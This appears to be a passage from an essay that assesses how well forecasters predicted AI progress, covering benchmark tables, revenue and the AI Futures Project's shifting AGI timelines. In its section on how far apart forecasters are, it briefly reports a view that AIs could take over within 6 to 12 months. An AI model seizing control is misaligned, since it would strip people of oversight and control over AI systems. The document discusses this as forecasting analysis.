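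Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also set a demanding goal, which was AI that could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. AGI that does only intellectual work needs no robots, and it could exist before industry made enough chips to replace most workers. Removing the steps for robots and mass production from their list as well raises the estimate to 11%.

Listing the required steps can still correct a forecast that considers only algorithms, because a sudden discovery would not provide power stations or end a war. But the probability of AGI is the total across all the ways it could happen, and multiplying the probabilities in one list of requirements covers only one of those ways.

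## Have forecasts of steady progress been too slow?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, while the heads of AI companies have tended to expect too much too soon. Forecasts of the wider economic effects have been more accurate. Most people expected no large change in output or employment by now, and there has been none.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

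According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Some were superforecasters, who had outstanding records of predicting world events in earlier contests, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease.

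In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On three tests of language models, superforecasters had given chances of 7% to 20% to the results that models achieved, and experts 21% to 44%.

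The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did, so a habit of expecting little from new technology can't explain the errors on AI. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned things that change slowly, which favours such a rule.

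### Eighteen months of faster progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

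| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
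| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd made his forecasts for both in August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and he was more optimistic than most. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then, a level that models passed more than three years early.

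The evidence on time horizons is weaker than Todd suggests. He writes that most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and that models got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the original medians as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded only the public's median, and METR's estimate for any single model is uncertain. But the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so it doubled in under three weeks. The experts had expected it to slightly more than double over eight months.

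Superforecasters did not always predict the slowest progress, either. In the same survey, they expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The public's median forecast was 2037.

AI revenue surprised even people who expected very fast progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion by then. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

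These misses are correlated. If models improve faster than people expect, they score higher on FrontierMath, complete longer tasks and earn more money. The scorecard therefore shows one large error measured in several ways, which is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than five independent errors would be.

### The problem that was meant to take thirty years

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when AI will reach various milestones. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the next survey. By Todd's account, its median was about 2054, slightly later than before despite a year of rapid progress. OpenAI's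 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after that survey.

Forecasters on the LEAP panel were closer, though their question was easier because it also counted substantial help from AI. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, might be a long way from having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

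A median of 2054 leaves some room for an early solution, so one result can't prove that the researchers' probabilities were unreasonable. Survey answers also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that researchers give substantially different dates when asked about automating every occupation instead of outperforming people at every task. It also says the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But such optimism can't explain why the dates for mathematics were far too late, since it would have made them too early.

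Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI itself, and survey estimates of when it will arrive have moved back and forth. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave even odds by 2060, and those in the next survey, a year later, gave even odds by 2047. A thirteen-year change in one year suggests that respondents don't hold firm views.

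### Why were the forecasts too slow?

In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue or slow to the older rate. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, which is sensible when both seem possible. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the halfway rate is 10 points a year, while the actual rate that followed was 14. From March 2025 to the end of 2026, the difference adds up to 7 points, or six months of progress at the faster rate. This mistake can explain a forecast that is some months late, but not one that is off by several years.

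Misreading exponential growth can cause much larger errors. If a model's score on a hard test starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. Someone who reads the first rise, from 2% to 4%, as a steady gain of 2 points every six months would expect only 10%. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this. Early gains look trivial even when they are proportionally as large as later ones.

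A score can't keep doubling once it passes 50%, so near the top it is better to follow the odds, the ratio of solved problems to unsolved ones. The record on FrontierMath rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40% a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 33. Another nine months at that rate gives 90%, close to the 94% that models reached in September 2026. However, OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% at about the time of the first figure. Starting from there, the same method gives only 54%. Either answer is much better than 32%, but the method still leaves a forecaster to decide which starting point represents the trend. (Todd made his forecast in August 2025, so he did not have the score for the end of the year.)

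The third cause was acceleration, to which Todd says he gave too little weight. Revenue forecasters made a similar mistake. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, many assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but the combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025.

### Forecasters who were about right

The evidence is mixed. In the first AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers predicted in 2016 when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events up to about 2023 and judged the overall record "just right".

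The survey that Epoch AI analysed is a harder test of the view that forecasters are always too slow. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
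|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

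On FrontierMath and RE-Bench the median forecast was almost exactly right, and on SWE-Bench Verified it was too high. These forecasters followed AI closely and were willing to believe in fast progress, which seems to have mattered more than general forecasting skill.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the next year slightly better than those who expected them earlier, though the difference could be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to people's views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting benchmark results is therefore a poor reason to prefer one person's date for AGI over another's.

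### Predictions that came too early

AI also has a long history of premature forecasts. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by 2000. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted five prominent predictions that had reached their deadlines by September 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. Hinton had thought that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

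These five predictions are too few to give a success rate, and they were chosen because they attracted attention. They also missed by very different amounts. AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, so Amodei's forecast looks about a year early. Radiologists are still working five years after the date Hinton gave.

The deadline for the most ambitious company forecast has not yet passed. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, engineering and mathematics. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Greenblatt was sceptical. AI has since proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, but mathematics is only one discipline, and its answers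 can be checked by computer.

LEAP's experts mostly rejected such early dates. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, the scenario closest to the company leaders' claims. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the experts were asked what share of the panel would choose that description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

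An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They must therefore have underestimated how much progress each unit of these inputs would produce.

Greenblatt's forecasts show how hard it is to avoid underestimating the pace of progress without overestimating it. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He cut this to about 15% by August, after the very large jumps he had thought possible had not come. He expected the length of task that models could complete to double about every 170 days. Reaching one-month tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He wrote that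 most of the remaining ways to automate AI research before 2028 would need a large breakthrough that broke the trend.

In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled the estimate again, to a little under 30% by the end of 2028. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.) METR's revised tests had put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 89 days, though for tasks at 50% reliability. Greenblatt had been right in August that no jump had occurred, but steady progress was then much faster than he expected, without the breakthrough he had thought necessary for such a pace.

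### Where are the economic effects?

Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on output or employment by now, and it hasn't. Murphy and colleagues likewise describe the overall effects on employment up to 2025 as small, though they cite some evidence of a significant decline in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also quote the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for about half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from building and equipping data centres, so we can infer little from it about whether AI was making other workers more productive.

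Rapid progress in AI can be hard to see in national statistics. By Todd's figures, people used AI for 5.7% of their work at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. If AI let them do that work a quarter faster, total output would be only about 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide.

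The same goes for revenue. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would reach 1% in a little over two years and 10% in a little over four, so the lack of a visible effect now is weak evidence about 2030. But revenue could reach 10% only if AI did a large part of the world's work. Growth would probably slow well before then if companies took years to reorganise around AI.

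In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that such reorganisation will set the pace. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly. Even if AI designs new drugs quickly, for example, patients must still wait years for clinical trials. They treat this delay as changeable, and ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

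They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Most of the forecasts above concern tasks with checkable answers, such as FrontierMath, programming tests and the Millennium problems. Forecasters may have underestimated progress on such tasks while being roughly right about others.

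Their view fits the figures for output and employment well, but it fits the revenue figures less well because customers have spent far more on AI, far sooner, than forecasters expected. It also applies better to hospitals and banks than to AI laboratories. A laboratory that wants to use AI for its own research does not need a clinical trial or a change in the law, so research could accelerate while the rest of the economy barely changed. In that case, the lack of economic disruption would not show how close AGI was. AI's ability to do open-ended research is more relevant, and the rejected papers are evidence for slower progress in that area.

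### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts regularly, and its revisions during 2026 can be traced step by step. Its model predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder: AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The median dates, from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved as follows:

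| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mainly from METR's time horizons. New models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also lowered the length of tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle at 80% reliability, from three years to about one.

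In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them U times as fast, the method assumes that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that U was 2, that U − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a U of 20. U − 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Each input is partly a guess. Lifland's full forecast had a median of 2030 and an 80% chance of a date between June 2027 and October 2070, so the median alone suggests more precision than he claims.

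The November revision was much larger. METR had found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Eighty per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

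They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI that a company would rather have, on its own, than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

Several calculations support the first date. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives the summer or early autumn of 2027. Extrapolating what researchers report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. In runs of the group's main model where AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. The median was later in the runs where the speed-up had also been only 1.2-fold in May.

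These methods share much of their evidence. Much of it comes from Anthropic, through METR's assessment, surveys of the company's staff or its figures on automated tasks, so a mistake about Anthropic would affect several of the dates. Selecting the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up also treats METR's uncertain estimate as known.

An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, and that a report like METR's is ten times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it is not. The chance of a large speed-up then rises to 29%, well short of certainty:

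(0.04 × 10) ÷ (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 0.29

This overstates the case for caution if the model was simply wrong, as Lifland and colleagues believe. They looked for the reason it failed but reached no firm conclusion. Changing the forecast was clearly justified, but a model that has just failed badly is a weak basis for dates as precise as February 2027.

### How far apart are forecasters now?

Christiano argued in 2018 that there would be plenty of warning, but his view has since changed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that very rapid progress was likely soon, that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that developers should pause until alignment and security were much better. If AI did take control in 2027, it would happen before the four-year doubling of world output that he had expected to come first.

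Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. He also points out that when growth is accelerating, small differences in the rate can change the arrival date by a lot. This also applies to the forecasts that turned out too slow.

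LEAP's experts are much further from the AI Futures Project's forecast. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives 35% to 65% before 2028 for AI at least as capable. LEAP's definition also requires AGI to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, which might delay it a little. The experts answered before METR's assessment and the autumn's results in mathematics, but those are unlikely to close a gap of more than a decade.

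### Did forecasters miss breakthroughs or misread trends?

In 2022, the tournament's forecasters did not foresee reasoning training, which did not yet exist, and earlier scores gave no sign that the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would more than double in 2024. Their surprise was therefore partly justified, but they should still have given Olympiad gold by 2025 more than a 2.3% chance, because language models were already improving quickly.

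From 2025 onwards, most of the forecasting error came from misreading trends. Reasoning models were already public, and forecasters could see the faster rate of progress. Those who expected it to continue, such as the AI Digest's respondents, forecast benchmark results well. Greenblatt, who was open to a large jump, found none in the first eight months of 2025. The later surprises are therefore good evidence that a breakthrough can bring years of faster progress that people are slow to believe in, but weak evidence that more breakthroughs of the same size are coming.

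The 2054 forecast was wrong for a different reason. AI had not yet solved any famous open problems, so AI researchers had no trend to extrapolate, and they guessed that solving one would require something current systems lacked. It mostly required better versions of methods they already had. People who think AGI needs a fundamentally new idea could be making the same mistake, although a proof is much easier to check than most of what AGI would have to do.

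The speed-up at Anthropic fits neither explanation well. The AI Futures Project built its model around AI speeding up AI research, yet it gave an effect this large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. If METR's estimate holds, a trend line fitted to the years before AI did much of the research will underestimate progress, even when the forecaster reads it correctly. If the acceleration came mainly from extra chips or from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, the November forecasts will probably turn out to be too early, like some before them.
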